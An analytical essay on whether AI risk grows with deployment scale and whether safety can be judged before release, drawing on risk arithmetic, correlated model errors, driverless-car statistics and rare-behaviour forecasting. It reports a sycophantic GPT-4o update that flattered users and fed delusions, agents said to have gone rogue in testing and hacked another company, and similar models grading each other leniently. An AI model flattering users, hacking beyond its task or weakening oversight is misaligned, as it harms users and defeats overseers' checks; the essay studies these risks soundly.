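# Does AI risk grow with how widely a system is used, and can safety be judged before it is adopted?

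## The two claims and what they mean

Companies sell artificial intelligence systems that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. These systems sometimes fail in harmful ways, and some people use them to do harm. Developers and governments therefore have to decide how much checking a system needs before release, and how the checking should change as more people use it. Two claims bear on that decision. The proportionality claim is that a system's total risk rises in proportion to how much people use it. The adoption-first claim is that nobody can assess a system's safety until people have put it to real use.

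Together, the two claims support releasing a new model in stages. If ten users create almost no risk, and laboratory tests reveal almost nothing, then a developer should release the model to ten users, watch, fix what breaks, and then let in a thousand. The proportionality claim is the reason to think the small release is safe, and the adoption-first claim is the reason to think it is necessary. If either claim is false, the policy needs some other defence. A developer who could learn the same things in a laboratory has less reason to experiment on customers, and a release to ten people is dangerous if they could do enormous damage with the model.

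### Why neither claim implies the other

The proportionality claim is about how much harm there is at different levels of use, and the adoption-first claim is about what people can find out and when, so one can be true while the other is false.

Political bias is one example. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, considers chat assistants that present information with a slight political slant. One slanted conversation hardly matters, but millions of them could shift what a society believes, so the risk grows with use. Yet a developer can detect the slant and roughly measure it by asking the model political questions before release, though this won't show how many voters would change their minds.

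A company may train a model and keep it on its own computers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 post from an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, includes theft among the risks of merely possessing such a model. If nobody can estimate whether thieves would get in, or what they would manage to do with the model, then the risk can't be measured in advance. Since the model has no customers, the risk also doesn't grow with the number of customers.

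Both claims look right in some cases. "AI as Normal Technology," an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes one. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis. It looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The model relied on a variable that recorded whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted it. The tool missed more cases as more hospitals used it, and the fault was discovered while it was in use.

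The sepsis tool is weaker evidence for the adoption-first claim than it seems. The fault was in its list of variables, where an auditor might have found it, though Narayanan and Kapoor think such errors are hard to catch. They also mention "Sydney", the early Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected conversations to run past a handful of turns. Anybody at the company could have held a long conversation with it before release. The adoption-first claim, taken strictly, is about faults that developers could not have found in testing, rather than faults they merely missed.

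### Harm, risk and the basic sum

Harm here means damage to people, property or institutions: lost money, injury, a distorted election. The severity of a failure is the amount of harm that one failure does. The per-use failure rate is the probability that one use of the system produces a given harmful behaviour, and that includes doing what a malicious user asks. Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it to a task, whether or not anyone ever does. Risk combines how likely harm is with how bad it would be, and the simplest way to combine them is to take an average, the expected harm:

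expected harm = number of uses × per-use failure rate × severity

Suppose, with invented numbers, people hold 100 million conversations a day with a chat assistant, and one in a million contains advice that costs the user $100. That makes 100 failures and $10,000 of expected harm a day. If the assistant's traffic doubles, the expected harm doubles to $20,000. Harm that grows strictly "in proportion" to use follows a straight line through zero on a graph.

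The line is straight only because the failure rate and the severity stayed where they were. Write N for the number of uses, p for the failure rate and s for the severity, and let p and s change as use grows:

H(N) = N × p(N) × s(N)

Doubling the use then multiplies expected harm by

H(2N) / H(N) = 2 × [p(2N) × s(2N)] / [p(N) × s(N)]

and this comes to exactly 2 only if the product of p and s is the same at both levels of use. (The two could in principle drift in opposite directions and cancel out, but there is no reason to count on that.) Say the new users are less careful than the old ones, and the failure rate climbs from one in a million to three in a million while traffic doubles. Expected harm goes from $10,000 to $60,000, six times as much. Or say the developer learns from the early failures and cuts the rate to a quarter of what it was. Then twice the traffic produces $5,000 of expected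 harm, half the original figure. Strict proportionality is therefore a factual assumption about failure rates and severity, and the multiplication sign doesn't supply it.

Using a single rate and a single severity is also a simplification, because a real system can fail in many ways, each with its own rate and severity. The total is the sum of the products for each kind of failure. A very rare kind of failure can still account for most of that total if it is severe enough.

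### What "proportional" can mean

The claim that AI risk is proportional to use could mean that total harm rises with use, that each use becomes riskier as use spreads, or that a system with few users is safe. People can easily argue for one of these and then rely on another.

The mildest claim is that total harm rises with use. It allows harm to grow faster or slower than use, and strict proportionality is the special case in which they grow at the same rate. The claim that each use becomes riskier contradicts strict proportionality, at least if severity stays fixed, because a rising failure rate makes total harm grow faster than use.

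The policy of releasing early to a few people depends on the statement that a little-used system is safe, which does not follow from the other statements. In a second invented example, people have run an AI agent (a program that takes actions on a computer by itself to reach a goal) only 200 times, and each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in a disaster costing $10 billion. The expected harm is 200 × 1/10,000 × $10 billion, or $200 million. With 400 runs it would be $400 million, so total expected harm still rises in proportion to use. Yet the agent at 200 runs carries 20,000 times the expected harm of the chat assistant at 100 million conversations. There is also about a 98% chance that all 200 runs avoid disaster, so its users would probably see a clean record.

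Proportionality alone doesn't establish whether a system is safe. It means that doubling a system's use doubles its risk, but it leaves open how steeply risk rises with use. Calling a system safe means comparing its risk with a level people have decided to accept, and that comparison depends heavily on the steepness.

There is another way for total harm to rise with use while a little-used system stays dangerous. Some of the risk may not depend on use at all:

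expected harm = fixed risk + (number of uses × per-use failure rate × severity)

Theft of a model may belong to the fixed part. METR points out that a developer can end the harm outside users do with a model by withdrawing it from the public, but the stored model remains worth stealing. With a fixed part in the sum, every extra use still adds harm, but the total is above zero even when nobody uses the model.

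Public deployment is release to people outside the company that developed the model, whether as a product or as a file they can download. Internal deployment is use inside that company, including for testing, without public release. METR also worries about internal deployment, because employees could misuse a model in secret or an agent could pursue goals that nobody gave it. Whether such harm belongs in the fixed part of the risk or the part that grows with the number of uses depends on what counts as a use.

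### Counting use

Deployment scale means how much people use a system. One can measure it by counting users, queries, running agents, or hours of autonomous work, and these counts can differ by orders of magnitude for a single system.

The most careful treatment of user counts is by Röttger and colleagues, who needed a number that regulators could apply. They define a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly. This excludes people who only read something a model wrote, since otherwise every major model's reach would include every internet user. They prefer to count users who send more than a set number of requests in a period such as a month, rather than counting requests, because one user may send a great many. Many businesses build their own apps on a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The model's developer then sees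 one customer where there may be a million people. Counting only API customers would therefore understate reach, to a degree the researchers call hard to quantify, so they propose adding the users that each app's operator reports.

As a measure of deployment, the share of adults who use a technology can make it seem widespread even when it accounts for little working time. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it only occasionally, so this came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours.

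Agents widen the gap between the number of customers and the amount of use. A customer who runs 1,000 agents for a day counts as one user but accounts for 24,000 agent-hours. A count of customers also leaves out whatever runs in the developer's own tests. For example, Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents went rogue during testing and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

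Access to tools also affects risk, although it is not a count. An agent that can send payments or change settings on a server may do more damage in an hour than a chatbot that can only return text. In the sum above, tools mostly change the severity and the failure rate, not the number of uses. The setting matters in a similar way, since a model with few users may still run in a hospital or a power grid. Röttger and colleagues mention this sense of "reach" but set it aside.

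The proportionality claim is therefore incomplete without a specific measure of use, such as the number of users or agent-hours. Suppose harm is proportional to agent-hours. If the number of users grows tenfold and each user runs agents for twice as long, harm grows twentyfold, so it is not proportional to the number of users.

### Who holds nearby views

Nobody appears to claim that risk grows in strict proportion to use. The closest claim is in the preamble to the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Its drafters wrote that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach" (European Commission, *Recital 110*). This means that risk rises with reach, but not necessarily in proportion to it. Besides capability and reach, they listed the model's autonomy and its access to tools as influences on risk. They also treated either high-impact capabilities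 or a large effect on the market through reach as enough to make a model a systemic risk (European Commission, *Recital 111*). A very capable model with few users can therefore qualify, so the drafters did not think that little use makes a system safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor hold a view close to the proportionality claim. They see benefits and risks as arising mainly from deployment, and much less from development, but they give no formula. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), which is mainly about misuse, argues that one has to specify a context before one can sensibly ask whether a model is safe. This is not quite the adoption-first claim, because a tester can specify a context, such as a phishing campaign against a company's staff, without waiting for the campaign to happen. Their later essay recommends audits before deployment to anticipate catastrophic failures.

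Some better-known views resemble the adoption-first claim. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) states that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and the company has long favoured iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps, watching how they behave in use, and correcting them before going further. OpenAI goes further in *How we think about safety and alignment*, holding that deployment helps safety if AI progress is continuous. But the 2023 page also reports more than six months of safety work on GPT-4 before its public release, and the later one keeps evaluations before deployment and allows for restricting some models to trusted users. OpenAI's view is that testing misses some things, a much weaker claim than that testing cannot assess safety. The EU law similarly states that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is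 on the market.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, compared AI to the jet airliner in TIME's *Yann LeCun* interview. He argued that airliners became very safe through decades of fine-tuning and careful engineering. He also called it stupid to build the first transatlantic jet and fill it with passengers without testing it. The magazine's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error behind today's aviation safety.

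Critics of both claims think the worst risks come from what a system can do. METR's staff argue that a model isn't completely safe just because it is undeployed, and they want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. Röttger and colleagues, who set out to study reach, also associate catastrophe with capabilities at the technological frontier, though they note that nobody agrees on how probable or severe those risks are. They judge that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes, but that its milder harms are almost certainly happening already. OpenAI's emphasis has also shifted. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that he expects progress on alignment and safety to set the company's pace from now on.

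## How harm grows with the number of uses

The best-known argument for locating AI risk in use is that a model may lack the context needed to tell whether a request is harmful. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which an attacker emails people to trick them into giving up a password or installing malicious software. The email itself is ordinary, and might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker doesn't need to show to the model that writes the email. To be sure of never helping with phishing, the model would have to refuse to write emails for anyone, including honest marketers.

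Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They also think developers can catch misuse by reviewing an account's history, since hundreds of requests together reveal much more about a user's purpose than any single one. They make exceptions for outputs that are harmful whatever anyone does with them, such as sexual images of children, which they think a model should refuse to produce. Their original example was sexual images of people who had not consented, but they replaced it after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether somebody consented.

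Cullen O'Keefe accepted several of these points in a reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He thinks some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed exceptions.

Neither side's position settles how harm grows with use. Phishing depends on context, but one attacker with a simple script can send a million emails from one account, so a model's number of users is a poor guide to the number of victims. The argument from context supports the more modest claim that much of the failure rate and severity depends on things outside the model.

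In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor add that people are slow to adopt AI for dangerous work. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these still run on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They think safety is a major reason, because testers struggle to anticipate every condition in which a complicated model will run, and regulators slow adoption further.

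If they are right, the early uses of a new model are mostly low-stakes, and a small release is safer than it would be if hospitals adopted the model first. But harm could later grow faster than use, because average severity rises once hospitals join, unless the systems have become more reliable by then. The delay also depends on someone having to approve the system, and no regulator or hospital board has to give approval before a person types their own suicidal thoughts into a chatbot.

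### Counting people in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains an estimate of how often that happens in ChatGPT, the company's chat assistant. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, so the sum is:

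800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

If the share stays the same, the number of people in this group will grow in proportion to weekly users, rising by 150,000 for every further 100 million users and reaching 1.5 million at a billion.

OpenAI acknowledges that the estimate is rough. Rare conditions are hard to count because even a good detector can flag more healthy people than sick ones. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would add 800,000 people to the weekly total, two thirds of the estimate.

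The 1.2 million figure counts ChatGPT users in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. OpenAI notes that emotional distress exists in every human society, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal people among them. The figure includes any who felt worse after the conversation as well as any who called a crisis line because the model suggested it.

Estimating how much harm follows from distress requires knowing how often the model responds badly and how much worse off a bad response leaves people. On OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updated GPT-5 model complied with the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% can't be multiplied by 1.2 million to estimate the number of bad conversations a week, because OpenAI picked the test conversations for their difficulty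 and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

Comparing users with non-users wouldn't show causation either, since lonely or desperate people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. A better study would give a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of users some months before the other half, then compare outcomes such as how many people in each group needed emergency care. This would measure the effect of the safeguard. Measuring the effect of the chatbot itself would require a similar group without access to it, which is hard to arrange for a free product that anyone can open.

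### One update for every user

Harm can also rise sharply while the number of users stays the same. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million users according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The update made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, especially through flattery and agreement. The model fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It also supported delusions, according to user reports in VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

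OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened. During training, the company scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring responses. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the new score, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

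Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, checked for dangerous responses to malicious users, and had experienced staff talk to the model. It also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people on the old version. The automated tests looked good and the users seemed to like the new model. None of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some of the staff said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

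Testing the update on more users would probably not have helped if OpenAI had kept judging it by whether they liked it. A flattering model does well on that measure because users like being flattered, which is also why it is a problem.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the company had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about another 24 hours. Users had the full update for around two days before any correction, and it was gone within about five days of the first release.

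Expected harm rose that weekend because the failure rate went up for all users at once, while the number of uses barely changed. A developer who predicted Saturday's harm from the relationship between harm and use up to Thursday would have been wrong, though we don't know by how much, because OpenAI has given no estimate of how many people the update harmed. Because everyone shared one model, OpenAI could also remove the fault for every user within a day or so, which it could not have done if people had been running their own downloaded copies.

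### When systems fail together

The sycophancy update is an example of correlated failures, which affect many users or copies at once because they share a model or an update. Correlation by itself doesn't change the average amount of harm. Suppose a million people use a system every day, and each has a 1 in 1,000 daily chance of a failure. If the failures are independent, about 1,000 people are affected each day, and the number almost always falls between 900 and 1,100. If the failures are perfectly correlated, no one is affected on 999 days out of 1,000, and all million people are affected on the remaining day. The average is 1,000 failures a day in both cases, and it doubles when the number of users doubles.

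The average itself starts to grow faster than use when people rely on each other as backup. Imagine ten emergency call centres that each receive 100 calls an hour and can handle 150. Some of them run on the same AI model, and when it fails, their calls go to the others. With k centres on the failed model, 100 × k calls need a new home and the other centres can take 50 × (10 − k) of them. Once k reaches 4, the number of unanswered calls per hour is:

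100k − 50(10 − k) = 150k − 500

If the model fails when two centres use it, every caller still gets through. If five use it, 250 calls an hour go unanswered, and if all ten do, 1,000 go unanswered. Doubling the model's use from five centres to ten therefore quadruples the harm of a failure, even though the model fails no more often.

Each centre may still have good reason to choose that model. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan described this problem mathematically in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their work, a shared system can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because its errors coincide. Researchers call this reliance on one system algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop.

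Buying from different companies would help the centres only if those companies' models fail on different occasions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This happened 60% of the time on the 71-model leaderboard, where random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the other, where guessing would give 13%. Models from the same company were more likely to choose the same wrong answer. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

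The same researchers then simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been about 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Some of that gap may be harmless, though, because accurate models would also agree about who is unsuited to a job.

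Simple agreement is a misleading measure for accurate models, which agree often just by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will match on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 for both right, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for both wrong). A standard correction takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could be:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

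If the two models matched on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. They too found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. They also found that models grading other models' answers gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. A company that uses one model to check another may therefore get less protection than it expects.

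Nikhil Garg, who worked on the leaderboard study, later co-wrote the most serious challenge to it. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. When they adjusted for each question's estimated difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. But the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and the correction removes the agreement that the blind spot caused. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, they seemed uncorrelated, and the correlation appeared only after other companies' models were added to the sample.

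It makes little difference to a caller who can't get through whether ten systems failed because they are alike or because the problem was hard. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, since buying from more companies won't help much with a problem that no model can solve.

Software offers a more direct test, because engineers have long tried to make it reliable by running several versions of a program and going with the majority. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which people had separately written the same missile-defence program, but used AI coding agents instead of people, with 23 models and three programming languages. They ran each of the 48 programs that passed 200 preliminary tests on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, when about 115 such cases would be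 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Voting still helped a good deal. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million inputs, and a group of three voting by majority failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average group of three would have failed on fewer than one, so correlation made voting much less effective than it would otherwise have been.

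Other results are less encouraging about voting, partly because they compare it with the best single model. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that no combination of 12 models beat the best single one on 224 programming problems. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one of the models had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

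These experiments are about wrong answers and faulty programs. A high rate of shared exam mistakes is only weak evidence about whether models from different companies would also deceive users or attack computers on the same occasions.

Raghavan himself has come to think that critics overstate the dangers of monoculture, at least in hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) observe that if 90 firms each hire one person from 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job however many algorithms the firms use. They also think faults may be easier to find and fix in one shared algorithm than in many different ones, and the quick withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is consistent with this. But their main argument depends on the number of jobs being fixed. The number of unanswered emergency calls is not fixed in this way, so the argument doesn't apply to systems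 that back each other up.

### Why harm can grow more slowly than use

Improving a system can offset the harm added by wider use. OpenAI estimates that its 2025 update to GPT-5 cut the rate of substandard responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%. If that is right, and people raise the subject as often as before, use would have to grow to about 2.9 times its old level (1 / 0.35) before the number of bad responses returned to its earlier level. From 800 million weekly users, that means about 2.3 billion. OpenAI judged the responses by its own standards, and its clinical reviewers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on sensitive conversations of this kind.

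Users also learn, but Narayanan and Kapoor mention that people need time to change their habits around a new product and find out how to avoid its risks. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a legal case will probably check the next one. Learning lowers the failure rate for experienced users, but if a product is growing fast, a large share of its users are beginners.

Defences outside the model can improve too. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices to which automated trading probably contributed, new rules introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. They leave the trading programs unchanged but reduce the damage those programs can do together. They are particularly useful against correlated failures because they act on the whole market.

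Harm from deliberate misuse may level off for the simpler reason that a limited number of people want to do it. Suppose 1,000 criminals are looking for a tool like a new model, and all of them sign up in its first month, when it has a million users. A year later it has 100 million users, but the number of criminals may have hardly changed. In that case most of the misuse was there from the beginning, and a developer who expected little misuse from a small release would badly underestimate it.

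Accidents may follow the opposite pattern. Early users of a new product are often enthusiasts who know its weaknesses, and later users may be less careful or more vulnerable. People also find new uses for a product they already have. OpenAI admits in its account of the sycophancy update that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work.

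Conversation length also affects risk. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes work to keep safeguards reliable in long conversations, which suggests that a hundred messages in one conversation can be riskier than a hundred spread over many short ones. A developer who predicts next year's failures by multiplying the failure rate among early users by the expected number of users is therefore assuming that new users will resemble the early ones, ask about the same things and talk for about as long.

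## Failures too rare to appear in tests

A developer can estimate a failure rate from early conversations only if some of them go wrong. If none do, the estimated rate is zero, and the developer would predict no failures however widely the system is used. Yet the true rate may be high enough to cause hundreds of failures in a billion conversations. This is the main statistical argument for the adoption-first claim.

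Suppose a chat assistant gives a seriously harmful answer once in every 10 million conversations. Its developer tests it on 1 million conversations and then releases it to the public, who have 1 billion conversations with it.

### The chance of seeing a failure

The failure rate p is 1 in 10 million here. One conversation goes well with probability 1 − p. If the conversations are independent, their probabilities multiply, so all n of them go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The remaining probability is the chance that something goes wrong:

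chance of at least one failure in n uses = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one answer in 10 million is harmful, a developer's test of 1 million answers has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999999^1,000,000) of producing at least one harmful answer. About nine times out of ten, the test finds none. Over 1 billion answers after release, the average number of harmful answers is 100 (1 billion × 1/10 million), and the total will usually be between 80 and 120.

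When n × p is small, the chance of seeing at least one failure is close to n × p. Here n × p is 0.1, and the exact chance is 0.095. The approximation becomes inaccurate for larger tests. A test of 10 million conversations would produce one harmful answer on average, but 37% of such tests would produce none. The developer would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

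### What a clean test rules out

In practice the developer doesn't know p, only that a million conversations went well. The useful question is then how high the failure rate could be without making that result surprising. Statisticians often call a result surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening, so the highest plausible rate is the one that solves:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

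p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A test of a million conversations with no failures is therefore consistent with a rate of 3 in a million, which would mean 3,000 harmful answers in the billion conversations after release. The true average in the example is 100, but the developer cannot tell 100 from 3,000 or from zero.

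The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one in 20 tests of this size would find no failures. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

| Conversations tested | Average number of failures seen | Chance of seeing at least one | Failures per billion that a clean test still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 3,000 |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% | 300 |
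| 30 million | 3 | 95% | 100 |
| 1 billion | 100 | almost 100% | 3 |

The rule also gives how large a test must be. To be 95% confident that a system will average less than one failure in a billion uses, a developer needs 3 billion trials without a failure, or three times as many trials as uses.

Whether anyone needs that much confidence depends on how much harm each failure would do. If each harmful answer costs a user $100, then 3,000 of them cost $300,000, and a clean test of a million conversations may be good enough. But if one failure could kill thousands of people, the same test provides almost no reassurance.

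This arithmetic supports the adoption-first claim less than it first seems to, because it applies to customers as well as testers. A small release that produces a million conversations without trouble could still be followed by 3,000 failures in the next billion. Rarity is a reason to run more trials, but these can be simulated as well as real. Customers do supply trials at little expense to the developer, and they ask things that testers wouldn't think of. But if the developer relies on them to find a failure this rare, it will usually be found when it harms somebody, after 10 million conversations on average.

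The rule also depends on conditions that real tests often fail to meet. The trials must be independent and resemble later use. Running the same 1,000 prompts 1,000 times each produces a million conversations but reveals little about a failure that depends on an unusual prompt. Reviewers must also notice the failures. If they catch only half of the harmful answers, the bound doubles to 6 in a million, or 6,000 in the billion.

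### The driverless car calculation

The best-known calculation of this kind is about driverless cars. In a 2016 report for RAND, an American research organisation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far such cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Americans had died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Treating each mile as a trial, the rule of three gives:

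3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years.

That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would occur. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet. If the cars were only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles. The death rate of safer cars is also harder to measure because there are fewer deaths to count.

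More common harms are far easier to study. The cars would need only 3.9 million injury-free miles to show that they injure people no more often than human drivers do. For deaths, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not establish the cars' safety before release, and that uncertainty might remain even with simulations and other methods. They recommended pilot studies and regulations designed to change as evidence arrives. Their conclusion is a careful version of the claim that safety can be judged only after adoption, limited to deaths and to test driving.

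Ten years later, the forecast can be compared with an actual record. Waymo, the largest American operator to publish its mileage, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly RAND's figure. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The 95% figure is based on a small number of crashes, which I estimate from the published data as about three for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers.

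Even so, Waymo does not report a separate result for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles for one to be statistically significant. RAND's 275 million miles would have been enough only if there were no deaths, and only for a comparison with the national death rate. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on the kinds of city streets it uses. Its driving has produced much evidence about injuries, but not yet enough about deaths to answer RAND's original question.

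An outside study reached similar results for injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall comparison used 64 driverless crashes. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

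IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they are required to report their crashes but not their miles. Even after a system is widely adopted, nobody can calculate its failure rate unless someone counts the uses as well as the failures. The institute considers the present federal reporting system too weak for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

The record also comes from a particular kind of driving. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) cautioned that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance, and Waymo notes that its cities get no appreciable snow and that its motorway mileage is limited. The record pools miles from many versions of the software, so it is unclear how well it applies to a new one.

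Simulation also let Waymo study fatal crashes without waiting for its own cars to be in them. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated each one with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is the company's own research, and it covers only crashes that people have already had, so it couldn't reveal a new kind of crash that only a machine would cause.

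### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Crash reconstruction gets around the rule of three by studying rare events directly. With language models, researchers can also get more information from each trial. In an ordinary safety test, they send the model a query and record whether its single answer passes or fails. But a model generates text partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal on one attempt and dangerous instructions on the next. Two queries can therefore both pass even if one would produce a harmful answer once in 50 attempts and the other once in a billion.

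Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, based a forecasting method on this difference. Most of them work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models they tested. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that an answer to it shows a given behaviour, such as instructions for making a poison. If each of n queries gets one answer, and query i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

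1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If the probabilities are equal, this reduces to the earlier formula. In practice they are extremely unequal, and much of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. A developer can try to forecast the highest probabilities in a large deployment from the highest ones in a small test.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows, even when the data as a whole look quite different. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

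score = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a riskier query. If the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score when scores are high. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the rarer queries that a larger deployment would contain.

An invented example shows what extending the line involves. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴. Going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 shrank the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. On a straight line of this kind, each further tenfold step shrinks it by a third again:

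- top 1 in 10,000: exponent 2.67, or about 1 harmful answer in 460 attempts
- top 1 in 100,000: exponent 1.78, or about 1 in 60

The developer may have seen no harmful answers in the test, but can now predict that a deployment of 100,000 queries will probably include one that produces a harmful answer about once in every 60 tries.

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small subsets of the queries and compared them with the results from larger ones. In most of these experiments, they calculated the probability that the model being tested would give one particular harmful sentence, or a key word in it, rather than collecting and judging whole answers. This takes much less computation but misses every other way of giving the same information.

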